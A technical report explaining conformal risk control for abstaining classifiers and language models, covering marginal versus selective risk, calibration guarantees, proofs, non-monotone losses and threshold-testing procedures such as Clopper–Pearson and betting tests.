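# Conformal risk control for accept-or-abstain decisions, with extensions to time series and distribution shift

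## What can be guaranteed when a model may answer or abstain?

Selective prediction is the branch of machine learning in which a model may decline to answer. A classifier that reads medical scans may pass a doubtful image to a radiologist, and a language model may reply "I don't know." The designer must decide how doubtful an input has to be before the system abstains, and would like a guarantee, for instance that no more than 5% of cases will end in a wrong answer. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), sets this cut-off from a sample of labelled cases. Its guarantee holds for any model, though a poor model will have to abstain more often.

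A promise of "5% wrong" is ambiguous in two ways. It may mean that 5% of all inputs get a wrong answer, or that 5% of the answers users receive are wrong. It may also hold on average over the samples of labelled cases the designer could have drawn, or with high probability for the sample actually drawn. Methods differ on both points, and a system can satisfy one reading while failing another badly.

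### Model, score and threshold

A selective predictor consists of a model, a risk score and a threshold. The model produces an answer for every input. The risk score, usually computed from the model's output, estimates how bad the answer is likely to be. Many papers instead use a confidence score, which is a risk score with the sign reversed. The predictor gives the model's answer when the risk score is at or below the threshold and abstains otherwise.

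A loss measures the harm of one output as a number between 0 and 1. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, but values in between are also possible. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, suggest using the semantic distance between a machine-written radiology report and an expert's, or the money a drug company wastes on an inactive compound.

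The threshold works as long as the score puts inputs in a sensible order, whatever its absolute values. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) makes this point, using the largest output of a network's final layer as a confidence score without treating it as a true probability. How well the score orders inputs greatly affects the error rate. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the paper compares this score with one that runs the network repeatedly with random parts of a layer switched off and measures how much the output varies. When the threshold was set to answer 60% of images, 10% of the answers were wrong with the first score and more than 20% with the second.

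The answer rate is the share of inputs on which the system answers. Plotting the error rate among those answers against the answer rate gives a curve. With a good score, the system makes almost no mistakes at the far left, where it answers only the few inputs it is surest of. The error rate rises as the threshold loosens, reaching the model's ordinary error rate when the system answers everything. A worthless score would give a flat line. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured points on such a curve for ResNet-50, an image classifier, by setting a maximum error rate and counting how many test images the system could still answer. It answered 26% of them at a limit of 2%, 49% at 5%, 65% at 10% and 96% at 25%.

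Selective-prediction papers use "coverage" to mean the answer rate. In conformal prediction, which returns a set of candidate labels or an interval of numbers instead of a single answer, "coverage" means the probability that the set or interval contains the truth. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) uses both senses in a single section. This report calls the first "answer rate" and the second "set coverage" because a system that never abstains can have 90% set coverage, while one with a 90% answer rate can get most of its answers wrong.

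### From Chow's reject option to a target error rate

The formal study of abstention goes back to Chao K. Chow. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow's 1957 paper derived the best possible classifier both when each abstention carries a fixed penalty and when the abstention rate is capped. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error rate and the reject rate.

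The loss-based rule assigns one loss to errors and another to abstaining. For each input, the system abstains when the expected loss of the best available answer exceeds the loss from abstaining. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a referral to a human has a loss of 0.2, the system should answer whenever the chance of error is below 20%.

The penalty for abstaining is often hard to set, though. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of a self-driving system that hands control back to the driver, where it is far from clear how large the penalty for a handover should be relative to that for a misclassification. A designer may find it easier to choose a tolerable error rate and have the system answer as often as that rate allows. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved that the best policy has the same form whether the designer fixes a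 penalty for abstaining, a maximum error among answers or a minimum answer rate. The policy is to answer when the expected loss at an input is below some cut-off, abstain when it is above, and decide by a weighted coin toss when it is exactly at the cut-off.

The cut-off equals the penalty for abstaining when there is one. When the error rate has a ceiling instead, the cut-off is at or above that ceiling, because very safe answers leave room for riskier ones. With a ceiling of 5%, for example, a system that sees many inputs with a 1% chance of error can also answer some with a 10% chance.

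This is a good reason to build abstaining systems around a single threshold, but it assumes that the designer knows the true expected loss at every input, which nobody does in practice. Geifman and El-Yaniv studied how to choose a threshold for a trained deep classifier using an imperfect score and a sample of labelled cases, and how to prove that the threshold keeps the error rate among answers under a stated target. Conformal risk control addresses a closely related problem with different mathematics.

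### Five per cent of what?

Write *L* for the loss of the model's answer on a new input, and *A* for the decision, with *A* = 1 if the system answers and *A* = 0 if it abstains. The **marginal risk** is

E[*L* · *A*],

the expected loss over all inputs, with each abstention counted as zero loss. The **selective risk** is

E[*L* | *A* = 1],

the expected loss among the inputs that the system answers. A simple identity links them:

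selective risk = marginal risk ÷ answer rate.

Since the answer rate is at most 1, the marginal risk never exceeds the selective risk, and the gap grows as the system answers less often. A system that answers one question in twenty, always incorrectly, has a marginal risk of only 5%.

To see how marginal risk differs from selective risk, suppose that a model has answered 19 questions whose correct answers are known, and rank its answers from most to least confident. The answers at ranks 3, 6, 9, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 19 are wrong, so the model errs on 8 of 19 questions, or 42%. A threshold that accepts only the first five answers accepts one wrong answer. The marginal risk is then about 5% (one error in 19 questions), and the selective risk is 20% (one error in five accepted answers). Both are estimates from a small sample. Other thresholds give the following figures.

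| Answers accepted | Wrong among them | Answer rate | Marginal risk | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 16% | 5% | 33% |
| 5 | 1 | 26% | 5% | 20% |
| 6 | 2 | 32% | 11% | 33% |
| 8 | 2 | 42% | 11% | 25% |
| 11 | 3 | 58% | 16% | 27% |
| 19 | 8 | 100% | 42% | 42% |

The marginal risk never falls as you read down the table, because each further answer adds either an error or nothing. The selective risk rises with every error and falls with every correct answer, so accepting five answers looks safer than accepting three. The original proof of conformal risk control therefore doesn't cover selective risk, because it needs a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold moves. Angelopoulos (2026) developed separate theory for losses that lack this property in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, with selective classification as a leading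 case.

Published results for language models show the same gap between marginal and selective risk. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly. Marginal risk therefore fell from 75% to 26%. Selective risk, which is marginal risk divided by the share of questions answered (99% and 48%), fell from 76% to 54%. The newer model improved on both measures, but most of the fall in marginal risk came from abstaining, and the answers it did give were still wrong more often than right.

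Some benchmarks report a different ratio, such as the "hallucination rate" that Artificial Analysis defines in *All evaluations*. This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that are not correct, including abstentions. Calculated from OpenAI's figures, it is 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 99% for o4-mini. It measures how often a model answers when it should have abstained, but neither the marginal nor the selective risk can be calculated from it alone.

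Which risk to control depends on who bears the loss. Bai and Jin recommend the marginal risk when there is a fixed limit on total harm. If a clinic sees 50 patients a day and the marginal risk is at most 5%, the expected total loss is at most 2.5 a day, however many patients the model handles. They recommend a selective criterion when only low-risk cases should go to the model at all. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, make a similar distinction. They would report the selective risk to a patient, who wants to know how far to trust a diagnosis that the system has already accepted. For comparing whole systems across all thresholds, they prefer the marginal risk, which they call "generalized risk", because it also covers the cases that the system might reject. A vendor who advertises only the marginal risk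 can improve it by answering less often, so anyone who will see only the answers needs either the selective risk or the answer rate alongside the marginal risk.

### Calibration data and exchangeability

To choose a threshold, the designer needs a calibration set of labelled cases that were not used in training. The designer freezes the model and the score, runs both on these cases and records the losses, as with the 19 answers above. If the model had learned from these cases, it would probably make fewer mistakes on them than on new ones.

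Exchangeability, the assumption that links the calibration cases to the next case, means that reordering all the cases, old and new, does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it, and so do draws without replacement from a fixed pool. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives an example that fits neither description: two binary variables that take the values (0,0) or (1,1) with probability 1/8 each, and (0,1) or (1,0) with probability 3/8 each. The variables are dependent, since they disagree three times out of four, but they are exchangeable because swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

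If we pool a new question with the 19 calibration questions and forget which one is new, exchangeability means that each of the 20 has probability 1/20 of being the new one. If the scores have no ties, the new question is therefore equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the confidence ranking. Under this assumption, the result holds for any model and any distribution of questions, so conformal methods need no further assumptions about either. Exchangeability fails when the new question comes from a different source, or when questions grow harder over time.

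### On average, or with high probability?

The threshold depends on which questions happen to be in the calibration set. A different set of 19 questions could have put the errors at other ranks, which would have changed the threshold and the risk when the model is used. A guarantee has to account for this randomness.

In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues bound the expected loss, averaged over the draw of both the calibration cases and the next case. Some calibration sets will therefore give a threshold whose risk is above the target, even though the average stays within it. Geifman and El-Yaniv set a stricter requirement, that the selective risk of the chosen threshold exceed the target with probability less than δ over the draw of the labelled sample. They set δ at 0.001 in their experiments. A hospital that will calibrate once and then use the same threshold for a year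 has good reason to want this stricter guarantee.

The difference between the average guarantee and the result from a given calibration set depends on the size of that set. For conformal prediction sets, the exact distribution of coverage is known. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows that with *n* independent calibration cases, no ties in the scores, a target miss rate of α and a whole number for (1−α)(*n*+1), the coverage obtained from a given calibration set follows a Beta distribution with parameters (1−α)(*n*+1) and α(*n*+1). With 19 cases and a target miss rate of 10%, this is Beta(18, 2), which has a mean of 90%, as the average guarantee requires, but a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. About 42% of calibration sets would lead to a miss rate above 10%, and about 8% to a miss rate above 20%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation drops below one percentage point.

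A designer can make the guarantee hold with high probability over calibration draws by aiming for a stricter target than the one required. The margin needed shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of calibration cases, so this may be impossible with a small sample. With 19 cases, the largest prediction sets that the calibration scores can define use the highest score as the cut-off, and even these miss more than 10% of the time for 13.5% of calibration draws. The designer therefore cannot have 90% confidence in a miss rate of at most 10% without returning every possible label.

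High-probability guarantees also need a stronger assumption. Exchangeability is enough for an average guarantee, but the Beta result requires independent draws from one distribution. For example, if 19 questions are drawn at random from a pool of 20 for calibration and the remaining one is the test case, the order is exchangeable, so an average guarantee holds. But the 19 calibration questions determine which question is left, so the system's risk of getting it wrong is either 0% or 100%. An average risk of 10% could therefore mean a risk of 100% for one calibration set in ten, and careful calibration cannot rule that out.

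Published work sometimes confuses the two kinds of guarantee. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) say that conformal risk control uses an exact confidence limit on the error rate to keep the selective risk under its target with probability at least 1−δ. The theorem in *Conformal Risk Control* bounds the expected loss, and only for losses that never rise as the threshold becomes more cautious. The guarantee Salem and colleagues describe is much closer to the goal that Geifman and El-Yaniv set.

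Both kinds of guarantee, even a high-probability bound on the selective risk, cover only the average over all answered questions. Hard questions can therefore have a far higher error rate while the overall rate stays within budget. In Salem and colleagues' own experiments, a system that used a single threshold for all multiple-choice questions exceeded its error budget in up to 47% of trials after a mild change in the mix of question groups.

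## How does conformal risk control choose a threshold, and why does it work?

Conformal risk control requires a system whose caution is set by a single parameter, λ. If the system can abstain, raising λ restricts its answers to inputs with lower risk scores. If it returns a set of candidate labels, raising λ adds labels to the set. The correct answer is known for every calibration case, so the designer can compute the loss *L*ᵢ(λ) for case *i* at each value of λ. The method uses these losses to choose a λ that keeps the expected loss on the next case at or below α.

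### The rule

Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that no loss rises as λ rises, and that no loss exceeds a ceiling *B*, which is 1 for losses between 0 and 1. They also assume that every loss is at or below the target at the most cautious setting. An abstaining system meets this last condition automatically, because refusing every input has zero loss. Their rule takes the smallest λ for which

(*L*₁(λ) + … + *L*ₙ(λ) + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α,

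or the most cautious setting if no λ passes.

The left-hand side is an average over *n* + 1 cases. The extra case is the next input, whose loss is still unknown and is therefore set to its largest possible value, *B*. With 999 calibration cases, a target of 10% and *B* = 1, the calibration losses may add up to at most 99, an average of 9.91%. With 99 cases they may add up to at most 9, an average of 9.09%. A very small calibration set cannot support a strict target. For a target of 1%, the designer needs at least 99 cases even if the model makes no mistakes on them, because with fewer cases the *B* term alone exceeds the limit.

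The extra *B* is needed because the average calibration loss fluctuates from one sample to the next, as the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues explains. Without *B*, any λ whose average calibration loss is at most α would pass, and a search for the smallest passing λ would tend to stop at a value where the calibration cases happened to have low losses.

### The proof

The proof compares the chosen threshold, λ̂, with a threshold λ* that nobody could compute in practice, because it depends on the loss of the next case. This λ* is the smallest λ at which the plain average of all *n* + 1 losses, including that one, is at most α.

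The first step uses exchangeability, which makes each of the *n* + 1 cases equally likely to be the new one, as in the pool of 20 questions earlier. λ* is defined using all *n* + 1 cases in the same way, so its value does not depend on which one is new. The expected loss of the new case at λ* is therefore the average of the *n* + 1 losses at λ*, which is at most α by the definition of λ*. (Right-continuity, a technical condition, ensures that the average is within the target at λ* itself, not only at thresholds just above it.) The same reasoning would not work for λ̂, because λ̂ is chosen without the new case.

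The second step uses the fact that the new case's true loss cannot exceed the ceiling *B*. Any λ that passes the real rule therefore also brings the average of all *n* + 1 losses to α or below, so λ̂ is at least as large as λ*.

Only the third step uses monotonicity, which means that more caution never raises a loss. Since λ̂ is at least as cautious as λ*, the new case's loss at λ̂ is no greater than at λ*. The expected loss at λ* is at most α, so the expected loss at λ̂ is too.

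The first step fails when the data are not exchangeable. For such data, the same paper gives a reweighted rule and a bound on the excess risk.

Angelopoulos later separated the role of monotonicity from the rest of the argument. He compares an algorithm that chooses the threshold without a given case to a reference algorithm that uses every case. The first algorithm is β-stable if its loss on the left-out case is, on average, at most β higher than the reference algorithm's. If the reference algorithm has a risk of at most α − β, then a β-stable algorithm has a risk of at most α, whatever the shape of the loss. With monotone losses, conformal risk control is β-stable with β = 0. Other losses need a separate argument that β is small.

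### How close the risk comes to the target

A rule could satisfy the guarantee by being far too cautious. Angelopoulos and colleagues rule this out with a lower bound: the expected loss is at least

α − 2*B*/(*n* + 1).

With 999 calibration cases and a target of 10%, the expected loss therefore lies between 9.8% and 10%. This result requires independent draws and non-negative losses that do not tend to jump at the same value of λ. The least cautious setting must also have a risk above the target, because a model that errs on 3% of inputs cannot reach a marginal risk of 10% even if it answers everything.

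One *B*/(*n* + 1) in the lower bound comes from setting the unseen loss to its maximum, *B*. The other comes from jumps in the losses. As λ rises, the average loss of the *n* + 1 cases falls in steps, and if no two cases jump at the same λ, each step is at most *B*/(*n* + 1). The average can therefore fall below the limit by at most one step. Some monotone losses come arbitrarily close to the lower bound, so no better bound holds for monotone losses in general.

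Conformal risk control needs a smaller margin than a standard confidence bound. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* that its margin is proportional to 1/*n*, rather than 1/√*n*. With 1,000 cases, the usual bound (Hoeffding's inequality) lowers the target by about 3.4 percentage points if it is allowed a 10% chance of failure, while conformal risk control lowers it by about 0.1. However, the standard bound's guarantee holds with high probability, while conformal risk control's holds only on average.

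The average guarantee only weakly limits the risk for a single calibration set. If the risk averages 5%, it can reach 50% for at most one calibration set in ten (Markov's inequality). Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues get a stronger limit by splitting the calibration set. For 90% confidence, the designer splits it into three parts, runs the rule on each and keeps the most cautious threshold. With independent draws, each part has at most a 1/*e* chance, about 37%, of giving a threshold whose risk is above *e* times the target. The final threshold's risk can exceed that level only if the risks of all three thresholds do, which has a probability of at most about 5%. To keep the risk under 5% this way, the designer would have to set a target of about 1.8% for each part.

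### Conformal prediction as a special case

Split conformal prediction is the standard way to build prediction sets from a frozen model and a separate calibration set. It gives each possible label a score for how badly the label fits the input, and the set contains every label that scores at most λ. Take the loss to be 1 when the set misses the true label and 0 otherwise. A calibration case then has a loss of 1 exactly when its true label scores above λ, and the rule becomes

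(number of calibration scores above λ + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The smallest λ that passes is the *k*th smallest calibration score, where *k* is (1 − α)(*n* + 1) rounded up. With 19 cases and a target miss rate of 10%, *k* is 18. Split conformal prediction uses the same cut-off, so the two methods give identical sets, and the bound on expected loss becomes the usual guarantee of at least 90% coverage. For this loss, the lower bound on expected loss is 1/(*n* + 1) below the target, compared with 2/(*n* + 1) in the general case.

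### The original experiments

Conformal risk control is useful mainly for losses that can take values between 0 and 1, and Angelopoulos and colleagues tested four of them. In polyp segmentation, a model marks the pixels that show a polyp in a gut image, and the loss is the share of polyp pixels it misses. For MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the loss is the share of object classes in the picture that the output omits. On ImageNet, the system may output a broader category instead of a specific label, and the loss is the distance in the category tree between its output and the nearest category that contains the true label, divided by the depth of the tree. For Natural Questions, a set of questions with reference answers, the loss is 1 minus the best word overlap between any candidate answer and any reference answer. The researchers randomly split each dataset into calibration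 and test cases 1,000 times.

| Task | Calibration cases | Target risk | Mean risk | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyp segmentation | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.0987 | 0.0114 |
| MS COCO | 4,000 | 0.10 | 0.0996 | 0.0052 |
| ImageNet hierarchy | 30,000 | 0.05 | 0.0499 | 0.0011 |
| Natural Questions | 2,500 | 0.30 | 0.2996 | 0.0150 |

All four means fall just below the target, about as close as the lower bound predicts. The last column shows how much the risk on a single split can differ from the mean. If the risks in the polyp experiment followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits had a measured risk above 10%. Some of that spread comes from measuring the risk on only 781 test images.

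### The rule for answering or abstaining

None of these four systems abstains. The method can be applied to one that does by counting the loss of the model's answer when the system answers and zero when it abstains. Making the threshold more cautious can only turn answers into abstentions, so it never increases this loss. The expected value of this loss is the marginal risk.

The designer does not even need to compute a threshold. Bai and Jin show that the following test makes the same decisions as conformal risk control, leaving aside ties between scores. For a new input, add up the losses of all calibration cases with a risk score at or below that of the new input, and answer if

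(1 + sum of those losses) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The 19 calibration answers from the previous section had errors at confidence ranks 3, 6, 9, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 19. With a target of 10%, the left-hand side can be at most 2/20, which allows no more than one wrong calibration answer ranked at or above the new one. The second error is at rank 6, so the rule accepts ranks 1 to 5 and answers a new question whenever the model is more confident than it was on the calibration question ranked sixth. A target of 15% would extend the accepted ranks to 8, and a target of 5% would reduce them to 2. With any target below 5%, the system would never answer.

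With losses of 0 and 1, the guarantee also has a much shorter proof. Pool the new question with the 19 old ones and look only at the questions that the model gets wrong. If the new question is one of them, the system answers it only when it is the most confident or second most confident error in the pool. Each of the 20 questions is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance that the new question is one of those two is 2/20, or 10%. (It is lower if the pool contains fewer than two errors.)

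This argument also shows that the error rate on the calibration set underestimates the threshold's risk. One wrong answer among 19 questions suggests a marginal risk of about 5%, but the risk averaged over calibration draws is 10% for any model that reliably makes at least two errors in 20 questions. This happens because the rule accepts answers right up to the next known error, and new errors can fall in the gap before it. The "+ 1" in the formula corrects for the underestimate.

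In the example, one in five accepted answers is wrong, yet the 10% limit on marginal risk still holds. It would hold even if the risk score were random. A model that errs on 42% of questions would then answer about 24% of all questions and get 42% of those answers wrong, for a marginal risk of 10%.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues applied this loss to Google's Gemini Pro language model. They sampled several responses to each question, used the model to judge which of them agreed, and took the number of agreeing responses as the confidence score. The system abstained when too few agreed. The researchers acknowledge that this score cannot detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time. The guarantee covers the marginal risk, because their formula counts an abstention as a loss of zero and keeps it in the average. Their description of the controlled quantity as the proportion of hallucinations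 in the responses might suggest a selective risk instead.

### When more caution can raise the loss

The rule can fail completely when the loss can rise with λ. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this with an artificial example that has many settings of λ, the last of which always has zero loss. At every other setting, the loss of each case is an independent coin toss, equal to 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. The rule goes through the settings in order and stops at the first where the calibration losses happen to be low enough. The next case still has an expected loss of *p* at that setting.

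Suppose there are 19 calibration cases, the target is 10% and *p* is one half. A setting passes if at most one of its 19 tosses is a loss, which happens about once in 26,000 tries. With 100 settings, the rule almost always reaches the safe one at the end, and the expected loss is about 0.2%. With 100,000 settings, some setting passes by luck 98% of the time, and the expected loss is 49%. Raising *p* and adding more settings can bring the expected loss arbitrarily close to *B*. The first two steps of the proof still hold, but the third fails because λ̂ can have a higher loss than λ* even though it is more cautious.

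More calibration data would remove the problem in this example. With 99 cases, the chance that any of the 100,000 settings passes by luck is less than one in a trillion. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) prove a general bound in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*. If the designer chooses among *m* settings using *n* independent cases, and the last setting has a risk of at most α, the expected loss exceeds α by at most an amount of order √(log *m* / *n*). For 100 settings and losses between 0 and 1, their formula limits the excess to 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 1.8 with 10,000. They also prove that for some distributions the rule exceeds its target by an amount of this order, so a sharper analysis could not remove the term. A designer can allow for the excess by subtracting the bound from the target beforehand, provided the last setting is safe enough to meet the lower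 target.

Many practical losses change much more smoothly than coin tosses. Angelopoulos measured the share of marked pixels that are not part of a polyp. This share can rise or fall as the model marks more pixels, but it usually changes smoothly. With 500 calibration images, he estimated β at about 0.00007, which is too small to matter. He obtained the estimate by resampling the calibration data, and he leaves open when such estimates are reliable.

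Another remedy is to make the loss monotone. For each case, Angelopoulos and colleagues replace the loss at λ with the highest loss at λ or any more cautious setting. The new loss can't rise with caution and is never below the original, so running the usual rule on it also keeps the original risk under the target. This changes nothing if the loss was already monotone, but if it is far from monotone, a high loss at one cautious setting raises the new loss at every looser setting. According to *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025), a loss that falls and then climbs again, like the curve *x*², leads to prediction sets too large to be informative. A milder version first averages the losses over the calibration set and then takes the highest average at λ or any more cautious setting. This version is proven to control the risk only in the limit of infinitely many calibration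 cases.

Aldirawi and colleagues measured the downside of these corrections on object detection in COCO images. Their loss combined the share of objects missed with a penalty for reporting more than three objects, so it could rise or fall as the setting changed. They used 2,500 calibration images, 200 settings and a target of 33%.

| Method | Splits with test risk above target | Mean number of detections |
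|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected rule | about 48% | 5.1 |
| Each loss made monotone | about 2% | 12.6 |
| Target lowered by their bound | about 1% | 8.7 |

The experiment is weak evidence that non-monotonicity did any harm here. The mean risk of the uncorrected rule was close to 33%, and the polyp experiment suggests that a perfectly monotone loss would have a rate of excess similar to the 48% seen here. The two corrected methods were safer on individual splits mainly because they used lower risk targets. The third method also lacked its formal guarantee, which required the last setting to have a risk below about 29%. The measured risk at that setting was about 32%.

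Making the loss monotone does not help control selective risk, the error rate among answered cases. Angelopoulos expresses a limit on selective risk as one on an ordinary expected loss by giving a correct answer a loss of 0, a wrong answer a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of α. The average loss is at most α exactly when the selective risk is at most α. Since every case ends in abstention at a strict enough threshold, the monotone version raises the loss of each correct answer from 0 to α. Every calibration loss is then at least α at every threshold, and the extra *B* pushes the total over the limit, so the system never answers. Controlling selective risk therefore requires different methods.

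## How can the error rate among answered cases be guaranteed?

Selective risk is a ratio whose denominator, the answer rate, shrinks as the threshold tightens, so the ratio can rise or fall. A stricter threshold also leaves fewer cases for estimating the error rate. One more error changes the measured rate by about an eighth of a percentage point when the threshold accepts 800 calibration cases, but by ten percentage points when it accepts ten. A designer who looks for a threshold with a low measured error rate will therefore often find one that accepted only a handful of cases and had few errors by chance.

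Most methods account for the randomness of the calibration draw with a high-probability guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over that draw, the deployed threshold has a selective risk of at most α. Some work from 2026 instead keeps the average guarantee of conformal risk control and studies how much the loss of monotonicity affects it.

### Testing a single threshold

The problem is easy if the designer fixes one threshold before looking at the calibration data. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) show in *COIN*, a method for question answering with language models, that when the calibration cases are independent draws, the accepted ones are independent draws from the population of accepted cases. Each accepted answer is therefore wrong with the same probability, the selective risk, and the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. This holds for any number of accepted cases,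 so the result is valid even though the denominator of the error rate is random.

The designer can then compute an upper confidence bound, a number that falls below the true selective risk with probability at most δ. The threshold passes if this bound is at most α.

Suppose that a threshold accepts 500 calibration answers, of which 25 are wrong, and that δ is 0.1 and the target is 10%. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, compares several bounds for this purpose. With *r* for the measured error rate and *m* for the number of accepted cases, the Hoeffding bound in that paper is

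*r* + √(ln(2/δ) / (2*m*)).

This gives 0.105, so the threshold fails, although the measured error rate is only half the target. Hoeffding's inequality uses nothing but the range of the losses, so it has to allow for losses that vary as much as a fair coin. The empirical Bernstein bound uses their measured variance *v* instead:

*r* + √(2*v* ln(2/δ) / *m*) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(*m* − 1)).

Here *v* is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and the bound is 0.088, so the threshold passes. The last term accounts for having to estimate the variance, and it can make the Bernstein bound higher than Hoeffding's. With 500 accepted cases, this happens when the error rate is between about 17% and 83%.

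Part of the difference in this example comes from the choice of constant. The Hoeffding formula uses ln(2/δ), which covers deviations in both directions, but an upper bound needs only ln(1/δ). With ln(1/δ), the Hoeffding bound is 0.098 and the threshold just passes.

For answers that are either right or wrong, the Clopper–Pearson bound is better than both. It is the largest error probability at which 25 or fewer errors in 500 would have at least a 10% chance of occurring, which is about 0.065. COIN uses this bound.

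| Bound | Value with 25 errors in 500 | Most errors that pass a 10% target |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, with ln(2/δ) | 10.5% | 22 |
| Hoeffding, with ln(1/δ) | 9.8% | 26 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 8.8% | 29 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 6.5% | about 40 |

Certifying a target error rate takes a minimum number of accepted answers, even when all of them are correct. If all *m* accepted answers are correct, the Clopper–Pearson bound meets the target only when (1 − α)^*m* is at most δ. With δ at 0.1, this takes 22 accepted answers for a target of 10%, 45 for 5% and 230 for 1%. The 19 calibration questions in the earlier example are too few to certify a selective risk of 10% at this confidence level, however good the model is.

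### Searching for a threshold

The designer wants the loosest threshold that passes, and so has to test many. An unsafe threshold, meaning one whose selective risk exceeds α, passes its test with probability at most δ. But if the designer tests 200 thresholds, many may be unsafe, and the chance that at least one unsafe threshold passes can be much higher than δ.

The crudest remedy is to divide δ by the number of thresholds (the Bonferroni correction). With 200 thresholds, each test then has a failure probability of 0.0005, which raises the Clopper–Pearson bound in the example from 6.5% to about 9%.

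Geifman and El-Yaniv reduce the number of tests with a binary search. Their algorithm sorts the labelled cases by confidence, places the threshold in the middle and computes an upper bound on the selective risk. If the bound is below the target, the search moves to looser thresholds, and otherwise to stricter ones. Each step halves the remaining range, so 1,000 cases need ten steps. Each step uses a tenth of δ, which gives a bound of about 7.8% in the example. The search suits a score for which the error rate rises steadily as the threshold loosens, because it never returns to a discarded half.

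*Learn then Test* (2021) treats the choice of any setting of a model as a series of hypothesis tests. For each threshold, the hypothesis to reject is that the risk exceeds α, and the p-value measures how surprising the calibration losses would be if that were true. One of the procedures in the paper, fixed-sequence testing, spends the whole of δ on every threshold. For an abstaining system it works like this:

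1. List the thresholds from strictest to loosest before looking at the calibration losses.
2. Test the first threshold at level δ. If it passes, test the next one, again at level δ.
3. Stop at the first failure and deploy the last threshold that passed. If none passed, abstain on every input.

Even with 200 tests at level δ, the probability of deploying an unsafe threshold is at most δ, because the scan stops at the first threshold that fails its test. An unsafe threshold can be deployed only if the first unsafe one on the list wrongly passes, which happens with probability at most δ. The position of that threshold depends on the model and the population, not on the calibration sample, so sampling error can lead to an unsafe deployment only through this one test. *Learn then Test* proves that the probability of certifying an unsafe setting is exactly the probability that this test passes.

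The guarantee holds even if risk does not rise steadily along the list. If the selective risk goes above α and comes back down, the scan stops near the first crossing and misses the safe thresholds beyond it, so the system answers fewer cases than it safely could. The same scan works for other outputs. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) starts with short lists of recommendations and lengthens them until a test fails, to limit the share of bad items.

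A single unlucky failure ends the scan, which begins at the strictest thresholds, where the fewest cases are accepted. The first threshold must therefore accept enough cases to be able to pass. Kotte scans 200 evenly spaced thresholds and leaves out those that accept fewer than 20 calibration cases. That minimum is too low for a 10% target, because the Hoeffding bound in the paper needs at least 150 accepted cases even if none has any loss. A scan that starts with fewer stops at once. *Learn then Test* partly protects against an early failure by allowing several starting points, for example 20 spread across the list, each with an equal share of δ.

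COIN raises its threshold step by step and keeps the largest value whose Clopper–Pearson bound is within the target. The δ guarantee holds for that value if the search stops at the first threshold whose bound exceeds the target. Searching past that point for a larger passing value would reintroduce the multiple-testing problem, since the bound is valid only for one threshold at a time.

### A test based on betting

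Clopper–Pearson doesn't apply to graded losses, such as the share of names that a model missed in a document. For these, Kotte also uses a test that works like a gambler's account. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and goes through the accepted calibration cases one by one, betting each time that the loss will be below α. After a loss of *r*, the wealth is multiplied by

1 + κ(α − *r*),

where κ is the size of the bet. The gambler may choose κ from the losses seen so far but must fix it before seeing the next one. In Kotte's version it lies between 0 and 0.5, and the first bet is zero.

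With a target of 10% and a constant bet of 0.5, each correct answer multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.05 and each wrong one by 0.55. If the true error rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the gambler breaks even on average. If the error rate is higher, the gambler loses on average. Large wealth is therefore evidence that the true error rate is below 10%.

By Ville's inequality, if a non-negative quantity starts at 1 and is never expected to grow, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ at 0.1, a wealth of 10 is therefore enough evidence for the threshold to pass. On the 500 answers with 25 errors, a gambler who always bets 0.5 would end with about 3,700. With 40 errors, even the best constant bet would end with only about 3.3, but the threshold would still pass under the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound. That bound therefore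 remains the better choice for right-or-wrong losses.

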